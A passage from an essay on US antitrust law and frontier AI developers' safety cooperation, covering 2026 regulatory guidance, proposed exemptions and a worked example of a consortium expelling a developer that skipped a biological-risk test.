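A shared auditor doesn't remove the problem, because competitors still have to stop work when one developer fails a test. If they also expelled any developer that refused to pause, they would be using one questionable agreement to enforce another.

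An agreement to run a test is easier to defend because each developer still decides what to build and when to release it, although the test may delay a release. The law firm Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between an agreement to slow development together and one to invest in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But the promise is weaker, because a developer could run the test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without becoming a defector. Developers that want failed tests to block a release would be legally safer if a law required it.

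### US guidance at the end of 2026

Developers have had little official guidance on where these limits lie. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. The FTC invited comments on topics including "conditional dealing with competitors", which seems to include sharing research only with companies that test. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and don't appear to have issued any by the end of the year.

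Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that officials were considering whether to extend to AI a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no frontier developer had yet asked to meet him. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In December, the department published a memo on companies' use of AI, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it mainly as a reminder of their obligations under current law.

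A developer can also ask the department to review a specific plan. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. A favourable reply is useful but doesn't bind the department permanently or stop a defector from suing.

### Do developers need more protection?

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a lawsuit, but that fear of one discourages cautious companies from trying. He proposes extending the NCRPA to pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. He also proposes an exemption for sharing safety information, like the one Congress created for cyber threats in 2015, and new guidelines with a safe harbour, meaning a description of conduct that regulators would treat as lawful.

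The safe harbours in the old guidelines would probably have been too narrow. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, but in a market of five equally large developers, any two would have 40%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete with it, so at most two of the five developers could have collaborated under it.

Many antitrust specialists see no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, as saying antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. Altman said in September that developers didn't need to wait for an exemption,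 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Others fear that large developers would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. One contributor to the Chamber's discussion warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

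The case for more protection is strongest for information sharing. Incident reports can prevent accidents, and they needn't contain prices or release dates. Even a small legal risk could stop a company's lawyers from approving them, so clear guidance would help. The critics have a better argument on exclusion, because the companies that decide whether A is a defector may also gain customers if A falls behind.

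Felstead's proposals would also do little to protect companies that agree not to work with a defector. His model for an information-sharing exemption covers companies that provide or exchange information, not companies that agree to withhold it. His change to the NCRPA covers pauses. Both could still strengthen exclusion indirectly, because developers that share more have more to withhold from a defector.

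### A consortium expels a member

Suppose the five developers form a consortium that pools incident reports and pays for a shared team of evaluators. Its contract requires every member to test new models for biological weapons risks. Developer A releases a model without running the test, and the other four expel it.

A could easily prove an agreement, because the contract provides for expulsion. It would probably argue that its four largest competitors had cut it off from something it needed to compete. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the per se rule could apply if the consortium had market power or exclusive access to something essential. Four of the five leading developers might well have market power, so their best reply may be that A can still build and sell models without the consortium. A might then argue that suspending its access to the evaluators would have been enough, without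 also withholding incident reports.

The more a developer needs what it loses, the better exclusion deters it, but the more suspicious the exclusion looks. There may still be a middle ground. In the earlier example, exclusion narrowly failed to deter a developer that could buy a substitute worth 0.6 whenever a rival refused to help. If the substitute were worth only 0.5, exclusion would reduce the defector's payoff by about 6.5, more than the 5 it saved by skipping the test. The defector could still get help elsewhere, which would support the consortium's argument that its research wasn't essential.

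The consortium's rules can reduce the legal risk, and most of the useful ones also make exclusion work better:

| Rule | How it helps in law | Effect on the sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for expulsion | Shows that members didn't invent an offence to remove a rival | Helps observers agree that the refusal was justified |
| Membership open to any developer that runs the tests | Makes the consortium look less like a closed club | Gives members more research partners to lose |
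| A hearing before expulsion | Provides evidence of a fair decision | Prevents some mistakes, but the defector may keep its access while it waits |
| Readmission after the missed test | Shows that the aim is testing | Gives the defector a reason to run the test |
| Independent evaluators decide whether a member tested | Keeps competitors from judging their rival | Makes the accusation more credible |
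| Members may still work with the defector separately | Avoids a wider boycott | Weakens the sanction |

A hearing helps but doesn't settle whether an expulsion is lawful. The Court explained in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that the lack of a hearing doesn't by itself make an expulsion illegal, although *Silver* had seemed to treat procedure as very important. The tests also have to be fair, so a consortium with excellent hearings would still be in legal trouble if its largest members chose a test that only they could afford.

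The consortium could suspend only A's access to new reports until the hearing, so that A doesn't keep receiving them throughout a long dispute. Readmission shouldn't be automatic. If A could skip a test, release its model early and rejoin as soon as it ran the test a week later, it might keep most of the advantage it gained. The consortium could require a few months of verified testing before readmitting A, as long as it applied the same period to everyone.

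Only the last rule in the table clearly weakens the sanction. In the running example, each partner in joint research is worth about 3.6 to a developer. If two of the other four continued to help A separately, A would still lose about 7.2, more than the 5 it saves by skipping a test. If three continued, A would lose only about 3.6, and exclusion would no longer deter it.

The consortium can publish the evaluators' findings and let each developer decide whether to keep working with A, but it can't safely threaten those that do. Developers asked for one-way help would still have their own reason to refuse. Those with a profitable joint project would probably continue, and the consortium might have to accept that to stay within the law.
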